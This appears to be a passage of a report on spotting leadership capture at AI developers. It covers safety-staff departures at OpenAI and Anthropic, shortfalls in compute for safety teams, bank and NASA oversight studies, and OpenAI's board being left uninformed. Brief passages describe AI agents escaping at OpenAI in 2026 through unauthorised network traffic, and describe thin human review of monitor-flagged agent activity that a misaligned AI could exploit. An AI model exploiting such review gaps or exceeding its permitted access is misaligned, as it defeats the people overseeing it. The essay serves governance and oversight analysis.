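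*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) followed 16,497 independent directors (board members from outside management) at 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010. In an average year, 7.5% of the directors left, and 37% of companies lost at least one. Most departures were routine, so the study needed a way to pick out the surprising ones.

The researchers used a survival model, which estimates how likely someone is to leave in the next year given that they have stayed until now. Being 70 or older roughly tripled a director's rate of departure, a poor attendance record doubled it, and a recent change of chief executive raised it by about a quarter. From these and other facts, the researchers calculated each director's chance of staying another year. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance had been above 75%. About 30% of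 the 7,154 departures met this test. One version of the model also included the company's recent performance, so that a departure would be less likely to count as a surprise if a struggling company had pushed the director out.

The table shows outcomes in the 12 months after a surprise departure, using that version of the model. The last column gives the study's regression results as odds relative to company-years without a surprise departure.

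| Event | Share of all company-years | Odds after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company restates its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 1.5 times higher |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 1.3 times higher |
| Share price has an exceptionally bad month | 13.8% | 1.2 times higher |
| Any of these, or a badly received acquisition | 18.8% | 1.25 times higher |

When the researchers combined all departures, the link with bad events disappeared. Expected departures did not predict bad events, which makes sense because most were retirements. A director retiring at seventy is not evidence of a problem in the company's accounts, and the board can plan for it years ahead.

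These effects are small. A sign's likelihood ratio cannot exceed its odds ratio, so even the figure for restatements would raise a 2% chance to only about 3%. None of these events is capture, and a director who sees a chief executive evading the board might have a stronger reason to leave than one who sees bad accounts, or might decide to stay and fight.

Investors seem to have noticed only part of the warning. The companies' shares fell by roughly half a percent around the announcement of a surprise departure, then lagged behind others by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month for the following year. Outsiders may instead overreact to departures from AI developers, where a resignation with a dramatic public letter gets far more attention than a quiet one.

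### Whether departures cause the trouble

A director's surprise departure could come before trouble either because the director saw it coming or because losing the director made the board worse at preventing it.

To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 directors who died in office. These directors did not leave to escape bad news, but if losing a director causes trouble, trouble should still follow their deaths. The researchers found no significant increase in bad events after the deaths and concluded that directors tend to leave because they expect trouble.

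This conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The estimate based on deaths was an increase of 17 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size, whereas the ordinary analysis found an increase of 3 points. The estimate based on deaths is therefore compatible with no effect or a large one. The estimates for lawsuits and restatements were slightly negative, which supports the researchers' conclusion. The researchers could not rule out that losing the director contributed to exceptionally bad months in the share price.

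A departure could do more harm at an AI developer than on an ordinary board. A company usually replaces a director who leaves, but it may close a safety team after the team's head leaves, as OpenAI has done more than once.

An empty post can also be a warning. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were reducing the value of its bonds, and it failed in March 2023. This one case isn't enough to conclude that such vacancies cause failures, but anyone who knows about a vacancy can measure how long it lasts without guessing why the last person left.

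Directors rarely explain why they leave, so their reasons are hard to guess. Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined a smaller set of announcements that included about 160 surprise departures, and only two of those directors cited disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also cite a 2013 working paper by Keren Bar-Hava and others, which found that directors generally do not give their true reasons for resigning. Observers should therefore pay more attention to whether a departure was surprising than to the stated reason.

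### OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has the longest public record of safety departures.

| Date | Who left the role | Stated reason | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, Superalignment | Leike cited a long disagreement over priorities | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, AGI Readiness | More freedom to work and publish independently | OpenAI split the staff among other teams |
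| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, Mission Alignment | New job as chief futurist | OpenAI moved all seven staff elsewhere |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, safety systems | None reported | An interim head took over, under a research executive |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, launch safety reports | Haste and a poor safety culture | No successor reported |

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to keep AI safe once it became much more capable than people. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, so his departure six months later was not much of a surprise. Leike resigned a couple of days later. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his disagreement with the leadership had reached a breaking point. He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power.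 OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, as Lawfare noted. Both men stayed in the field, Leike by joining Anthropic and Sutskever by founding a competing company, Safe Superintelligence.

By August 2024, only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nobody had coordinated the departures and that it was "just people sort of individually giving up". Those who left may still have been reacting to the same thing.

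Brundage, who left in October, was milder in his criticism, saying that companies were cutting corners on safety without singling out OpenAI. However, OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led and moved its staff to other teams, according to Fortune (2024). For someone monitoring the company's checks, the team's closure was probably more important than his reasons for leaving.

Some safety leaders leave their roles without leaving the company, so a count of resignations would miss them. In 2025, OpenAI's head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare team, which he described as a return to hands-on work. OpenAI gave responsibility for safety governance to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who left the company in July 2026.

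Achiam also changed roles before he left. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Altman put him in charge of the new Mission Alignment team in September 2024, on the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her surprise departure. The team was meant to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. It closed in February 2026, according to Gizmodo. Achiam resigned about five months later, after nine years of safety research, and Heidecke's exit became public the same week.

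Heidecke left after a reorganisation that put safety and research under one executive. WIRED's Zeff wrote that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose job expanded to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In his memo to staff, he also said faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate.

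Chen's explanation could well be true. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may find problems earlier than staff who see a model only when it is nearly finished. But the head of safety now answers to someone who is also responsible for research and may have to choose between the two. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The important question, which the announcement doesn't answer, is whether Jain or her successor can take an objection past Glaese to the board's safety committee.

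OpenAI executives outside safety were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Altman's deputy Fidji Simo, who had been on medical leave, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had been in the job for less than a year. One unnamed source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders before the company's stock-market listing. When sales leaders and safety leaders leave at the same time, a general shake-up is a better explanation than a campaign against the safety teams.

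However, those exits concentrated authority. Axios reported that co-founder Greg Brockman was becoming more involved at every level of the company, and Zeff reported that he would run both the product teams and sales strategy. A company may want this for commercial reasons, but it leaves fewer senior people who could disagree with the founders, and that is more relevant to capture than the number of executives who left.

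Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic, arguing that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to copy the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear power plants. But he also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

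This is a serious criticism of how OpenAI manages risk, but as reported it is not an accusation that the leaders have escaped their board's control. Robinson's testimony would be more informative on the narrower question of whether anyone changed or withheld the findings in his reports before the safety committee saw them.

Bot Mutiny also mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's resignation. Observers should record dismissals separately from resignations, because leaders choose whom to dismiss. Most companies punish leaks, so a dismissal over a leak is a strong sign of capture only if the staff had been trying to inform a director, a regulator or someone else who could check the leaders' power.

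### Coxon and the people who stayed

Anthropic has had fewer public resignations of this kind. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, left in February 2026. In an open letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. The remark about values might be about Anthropic, but it is too vague for an outsider to infer anything from it about who controls the company.

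Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a clearer test. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that competitors would be less careful. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) adds that he thought people were underestimating what AI could do.

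Coxon could have written the same letter even if Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust were working perfectly, because a well-governed company can decide to race to build AGI. If the founders had captured the company, his letter would probably have been much the same. The likelihood ratio of his resignation for capture is therefore close to 1, however alarming the letter may be as a warning about AI.

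Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. If Marks is right, many senior people would cite AI risk when leaving even a healthy developer, so citing it is weak evidence of capture.

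Staff who speak publicly about problems and keep their jobs are some evidence that a check is working. Hubinger's job is to find problems, and he could tell the public about a very large one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers, signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. If leaders later demoted the people who spoke or removed their access to models, that would be a much stronger sign of capture than Coxon's departure.

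This evidence is limited because leaders may tolerate alarming statements about AI in general that do not threaten their own position. Anthropic's founders have said similar things. A harder test would be whether an employee could say publicly that the chief executive had misled the board and still be working there a year later.

### Ordinary reasons to leave

Senior staff leave AI developers often enough that a few departures are very weak evidence of capture. Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years there. This is partly because the company has grown quickly, but it also suggests that people do not stay long.

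Several senior safety staff can leave in the same year by coincidence. Suppose a developer has ten such staff, and each independently has a 20% chance of leaving in any year for ordinary reasons. At least one would leave in 89% of years, and three or more in about a third. In practice, people often follow a friend or a manager, so clusters of innocent departures are probably more common than this.

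Some safety leaders leave to join competitors or start new companies. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab with other OpenAI researchers. Barret Zoph left OpenAI on the same day as Murati but later came back, which people are unlikely to do if they left because they thought the company's leaders were out of control. A safety researcher who joins a direct competitor may have left over safety, money or both, so where they go is weak evidence of why they left.

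Stock-market listings also affect when people leave. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list in 2026. Once employees can sell their shares, some will have enough money to stop working, so observers should expect more departures then. Most people would need a strong reason to give up shares by resigning just before a listing, so the timing of such a resignation is much more informative than if the person could keep their shares.

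Exhaustion and illness are common among safety leaders and directors, and outsiders can rarely check whether they are the real reason for a departure. They are also convenient explanations for someone who would rather not criticise an employer. It is usually best to record the stated reason, give it little weight, and look at what the company did with the position after the person left.

### What silence means

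Some people who leave are not free to talk. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI abandoned these terms within days of the report.

If an agreement penalizes departing employees for speaking out, a contented employee and a horrified one may both say nothing. When nearly everyone stays silent, silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence either way. Speaking out is more informative because the person risks a penalty by doing it, although what they say still matters.

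Observers should find out which terms applied when somebody left. After OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement restriction, silence became only slightly more reassuring. Former employees may still hold shares that would lose value in a scandal, be bound by ordinary confidentiality rules, want to work in the field again, or think that a private conversation with a director would achieve more.

Public resignations are also hard to compare between companies. A developer with none may have satisfied staff, strict exit agreements or a workforce that never expected to influence decisions. Until observers know which, they should not treat having few public critics as evidence that a company's checks are strong.

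### How to record a departure

Observers can reduce the influence of headlines by answering the same questions about every departure, including the quiet ones:

1. **Role.** Could the person stop a release or investigate the leaders, or only give advice? Did they see information that few others saw?
2. **Surprise.** Do age, time in the job, workload, a recent reorganisation or the company's known troubles explain the exit? It helps to write down each senior person's chance of leaving at the start of the year.
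3. **Stated reason.** Did the person complain about AI risk in general, about the company's caution, or about leaders who misled or overruled a check? What restrictions applied to them?
4. **Successor.** How long was the post empty? Does the new person have the same powers, and who chose them?
5. **Reporting line.** Does the team now answer to somebody whose work it is supposed to examine? Can it still reach the board directly?
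6. **Clustering.** Who else left in the 12 months before and after, and did departures also rise among staff with no safety role?

Two people should answer the questions separately and then compare their answers. They should revisit each case after six months, because the successor and the new reporting line may not be known at first.

Here is how three of the cases look:

| | Heidecke | Robinson | Coxon |
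|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | None known | None known | None known |
| Surprise | Partly explained by a reorganisation | Yes | Yes |
| Stated reason | None reported | Haste and culture | The race between companies |
| Successor | Interim, from inside the company | None reported | Not an oversight post |
| New reporting line | Yes, to a research executive | None reported | No |
| Cluster | Yes, along with commercial leaders | Three months after Heidecke | No, but colleagues agreed publicly |

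Of the three departures, Heidecke's is the strongest evidence of capture because it came with a change in who supervises an oversight team, although he said the least. A cautious observer might give it a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2, Robinson's about 1.2 and Coxon's about 1. These numbers are judgements, not measurements. Multiplying the first two would be a mistake if Heidecke and Robinson were reacting to the same hurried launches.

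The evidence of capture would be much stronger if a member of the board's safety committee resigned unexpectedly and said that management had hidden test results from the committee, and the seat then stayed empty or went to an ally of the chief executive. This should be very rare at a healthy company, and none of the resignations described here comes close to it. Leike's stated reason is the most similar, since he described a conflict with the leadership, but that conflict was about priorities, and he had no known power to block a release.

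### When AI agents replace staff

Departures will probably become less informative as AI takes over more of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how developers are passing research, review and eventually decisions to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. At Anthropic, agents led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 working days of agent effort for every day of human work.

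Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people examine about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that a misaligned AI could exploit the limited human review, but it also matters for capture because examining 50 records a week takes very few people. If leaders replaced those people with another AI monitor, the company would lose human witnesses, and nobody in that job could resign in protest.

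Fewer people would also know enough to object. An engineer who wrote the code for a hidden loyalty would have known its purpose, but a manager who supervises hundreds of agents might never see that code. The manager could leave for ordinary reasons and honestly report that nothing was wrong.

The people who still make the final decisions will become more important to watch. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have handed over less of their decision-making to AI than any other part of the work. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers in charge of safety frameworks still approve the most important steps. The companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028. Until then, a surprise departure from this group should count for more than a similar one did in 2024, when many other employees could have seen the same problem. Observers should also record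 when a developer gives one of these people's powers to an AI system, even if nobody leaves.

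## Compute, money and staff for oversight teams

An oversight team can keep all its staff and still become ineffective if it lacks the chips to run its experiments. Studying a frontier model takes a lot of compute, meaning processing time on specialised chips called GPUs. A developer divides its chips among safety work, capability research and customers, and executives can change the split without a vote or an announcement.

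### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company closed in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got close to that amount.

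According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute. Senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 still produced some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

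According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1–2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. This fits Kahn's account, but few people would have known the figures, so the two reports may not be independent.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the problem began. Five said access to compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both could be true, but the timing matters for detecting capture. If OpenAI never meant to deliver the compute, the shortage shows that its public promises were unreliable but is little evidence that control of the company changed.

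Even a decline after November would have two plausible explanations. Altman's allies may have cared less about a team whose co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted to dismiss Altman, or the team may have lost its best advocate. Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis, and Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. If that was the reason, the team's share could have fallen without anyone intending to weaken the team.

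The case is also weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. The team had no known power to stop a release or investigate executives, so depriving it of chips did little to weaken oversight of the executives.

### Why nobody could verify the pledge

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Outsiders also didn't know how much compute OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023, or whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

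Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the pledge would soon have been small relative to its total compute, because 20% of a fixed stock is a fixed amount. Suppose the stock was 100 units, the same as the company's compute use in the first year. The pledge is then worth 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads it evenly over four years. For the table, suppose also that total compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

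| Year of the pledge | Total compute | Pledged compute | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 3 | 625 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1,563 | 5 | 0.3% |

If OpenAI instead gave the team nothing for three years, it could deliver all 20 units in the fourth with about five days of that year's compute. Under the most generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year, and its share of the total would fall from 20% to 1.3%.

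The assumed growth rate is probably too low. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year. If OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as its spending, the share in the fourth year would be 0.2%, and falling chip prices would make it even smaller.

The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% is well below the 5% that an even spread would have required in the first year, but it is consistent with reading the promise as allowing most of the compute to come at the end. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still argue that it has time to keep its promise, although the team it made the promise about no longer exists.

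*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a developer that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed shares Gan tried, the developer lost little by committing to one before knowing how well safety research works, unless the safety research also made the AI more capable. This tests a version of an argument a developer might use to defend a vague pledge, that nobody can know in advance how much compute safety research will need.

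Timing also matters in Gan's model. When extra safety compute comes from customers, the baseline plan uses it early, which cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%. Those percentages depend on assumptions about safety research that nobody can yet test. Still, acting early makes sense because research that arrives after a dangerous model cannot make that model safer. A compute pledge is therefore badly designed if the developer can wait until its final week to fulfil it.

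### Better measures

A useful measure compares safety work with everything else the developer is doing at the time, so that safety work's share cannot shrink unnoticed as the developer grows. No single measure is enough, because leaders can inflate most of them.

| Measure | How leaders could flatter it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research compute each quarter | Relabel product work as safety | Anthropic's estimate for one week |
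| Share of extra compute requests refused, and days waited, compared with other teams | Discourage the team from asking | Anonymous accounts from OpenAI |
| Oversight staff per 100 research and product staff | Change job titles | Scattered counts from reporters and former staff |
| Share of the team's work run on the newest chips | Move only its least important jobs to them | One press report about OpenAI |
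| Staff hours and days spent checking a model, compared with building it | Count automated tests whose results nobody reads | Some Anthropic figures on how it oversees AI agents |

Developers seem to have published a direct figure for only the first of the five measures. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI used about 12%.

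This 6% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's compute (an invented figure), safety would have 3% of the total. A single week is also a poor guide to a year, because one large training run could temporarily lower the share. The figure is most useful as a baseline, and a second one calculated the same way would be more informative than the first.

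Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and the boundary is hard to draw. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it safer and easier to sell. Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a developer that counted safety-adjacent projects could report almost any share it liked as safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor such figures. The evaluators may be most useful for checking what Anthropic has counted as safety.

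A reasonable objection to using shares at all is that a safety team with a shrinking share can still have far more compute than before. By one estimate (You), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At the new rate, 1% comes to about $400 million a year, almost as much as the company spent on all its compute in 2023.

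Larger models cost more to test, and more frequent releases give an oversight team more to check. It seems best to record both the team's share of the developer's resources and the absolute amount, then ask which planned tests the team couldn't run, because a list of cancelled tests would be harder to explain away than any percentage.

### Evidence from banks

Banks offer some evidence that the standing of risk staff predicts trouble. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together owned 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings, they built a yearly index of the strength of each bank's risk management, using six facts:

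- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The researchers then looked at tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, an index one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical method. Relative to the average tail risk of 4.7%, that is a loss of about 4.1% to 4.4% on the worst days. Banks with a stronger index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis.

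Two other results bear more directly on capture. Banks whose chief executives had served longer tended to have weaker risk management, and banks with more independent directors tended to have stronger risk management. We would expect both results if powerful chief executives keep their risk officers weak. But long-serving chief executives may run different kinds of banks, and the link with independent directors disappeared in an analysis of changes within each bank.

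Weak oversight also persisted. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. An AI developer's safety team may similarly have been poorly resourced for years, which is a good reason to worry about the developer but doesn't suggest that capture has just begun.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a stronger risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from extra tests that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, though they accept that such changes probably matter. The evidence on pay is weaker than that for the whole index. Banks had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases, so the researchers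 estimated most of the pay ratios. On its own, the ratio helped to distinguish riskier banks from safer ones, but changes in a bank's ratio did not significantly predict changes in its risk.

Creating an oversight post is not enough to reduce risk, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The researchers compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and with banks just below the size limits. They found that neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and they found weak evidence that the officers increased it.

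These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because a bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy its supervisor without giving the officer any power. By 2008, every bank in the earlier study had such an officer under its broad definition, so having one could not distinguish the banks that were about to suffer most. Similarly, observers of an AI developer should give it little credit for having a head of safety until they know the person's rank, budget and access. Once a developer is listed in the United States, observers can at least check whether that person is among its five highest-paid executives.

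### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. The 13-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on more than 200 formal interviews and 30,000 documents. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's history and culture as to the foam.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found "chronic understaffing" in the shuttle's safety organisation. The manager responsible for the whole programme's safety had a safety staff of one. The programme also had to buy safety services from NASA's regional centres, so its budget affected how much checking it received. The safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to check.

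Reviewers warned NASA about this lack of independence after the Challenger disaster in 1986, in 1990 and around 2000. The 1990 review found that safety offices at the centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. NASA never moved to central funding. In 1996, another outside panel concluded that handing shuttle operations to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks, but three years later, after several close calls, a new team gave a stern warning.

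The board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's submarine programmes, which keep funding and technical authority over safety away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, an independent body that checks Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets could explain some of the gap.

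NASA's experience suggests that, besides the measures above, it is worth tracking who can cut the oversight team's budget. At OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, the executives who decided on the Superalignment team's requests also had to supply chips for other research. Letting only the board's safety committee reduce the budget would remove that conflict.

The NASA case shows that a check can fail because it lacks people and money, but nobody was trying to take over the agency, and the board thought that NASA's checks had eroded "slowly and unintentionally". Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that NASA cut the whole shuttle budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, so a fall in safety staff alone would not have meant that managers were targeting safety. The warnings also came up to 17 years before the accident, so they were of little use for predicting its date. Because the investigators started from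 a disaster, they could not say how many equally understaffed programmes never had one.

### Innocent explanations

**Chips may be scarce for everyone.** Most research teams want more compute than they get, and a developer with paying customers waiting has a reason to refuse them. Kahn's report gives no refusal rate for OpenAI's other teams, so readers cannot tell how much worse Superalignment fared. If the company refused 50% of safety researchers' requests and 45% of other researchers' requests, it was probably just short of chips. A comparison should use projects of similar size, since large requests are easier to refuse.

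The Superalignment team's work may have moved elsewhere within OpenAI. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote at the time that they wanted safety and capability work to be closely connected, with more testing of models still in development. Total spending on safety could therefore have risen even as the separate team disappeared.

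Moving safety researchers into product teams can weaken oversight, even when the developer's explanation for the move is plausible. NASA's Kennedy Space Center moved its safety staff into the department that prepared shuttles for launch, and the accident board concluded that this made them more dependent on the programme and weakened oversight. After such a move, observers should check how much of the researchers' time still goes to finding problems and whether a product manager can reassign them before a launch.

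**Safety research may now need less compute.** New methods might get the same result from smaller models or fewer experiments. The simplest test is whether the team still asks for more compute, since a team that needs less should stop asking. Superalignment's managers repeatedly refused its continued requests for more.

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, considers the stronger explanation that OpenAI had decided the team's work was obsolete. He rejects it because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable, perhaps without leaving the company. This is a fair argument that the two men did not think the work was finished. But Salib's conclusion, that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, describes drift rather than capture.

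A fall in the oversight teams' share of compute should have a likelihood ratio barely above 1, because it is common at a fast-growing company. A ratio of perhaps 1.5 to 2 would be reasonable if a developer refused its safety teams' requests for compute much more often than those of other teams with similar needs and could not explain why. Refusals of small requests would be the most worrying, because a shortage of chips would be a poor excuse for them. Examples include denying the few chips needed for a test that the safety committee had requested before a release, or for an audit of how executives use the strongest model.

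## What the board is told and can do

Directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise, and few directors of an AI developer could find a technical problem without help. A board can therefore gradually lose the ability to use its formal powers while still holding all of them.

### How a board loses its grip

Management can weaken a board without breaking any rule. It can send test results the night before a vote, or summarise them so that a serious finding looks minor. Directors who never meet safety staff alone cannot compare the summary with what the staff believe. Without an independent adviser, they also rely on management to explain the results. If the chief executive helps choose new directors, the board will probably end up with fewer directors who question what management tells them.

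Late information is not always a sign of concealment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI handled the escape of its AI agents in mid-2026. Engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the directors heard nothing in June, management may have had nothing clear to tell them. A better test is how long management took to inform the board once it understood the problem.

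### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit company that built its products. Three former members of that board testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million, argued that it had abandoned its charitable mission.

Helen Toner testified that directors were routinely not told about major developments, including the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for one of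 Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence needs corroboration, which Tasha McCauley provided when she told the court that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, gave a reasonable answer in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Management may honestly have thought there was little to report.

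That explanation works less well for a release in India. In an April 2026 investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. McCauley learned of it only because an employee asked her, as she was leaving a board meeting, whether she knew about "the breach."

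Directors also describe being given incorrect information. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist*, Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Toner also said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company but had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name to set it up quickly and that he had no financial stake in it.

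A false statement about a safety approval is stronger evidence than an omission, because busy executives often leave things out. It is also easier to check. Toner needed only one document, and a director with a written right to see such documents could have asked for them routinely.

The directors also struggled to trust one another's intentions. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director by saying that she wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a May 2026 news report. She told the court that the board's job was to oversee the for-profit company, and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question".

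Even a board's own records may be unreliable. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz cite notes from the time showing that he voted against it, but the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI told them that several employees remembered him abstaining.

### Five days in November 2023

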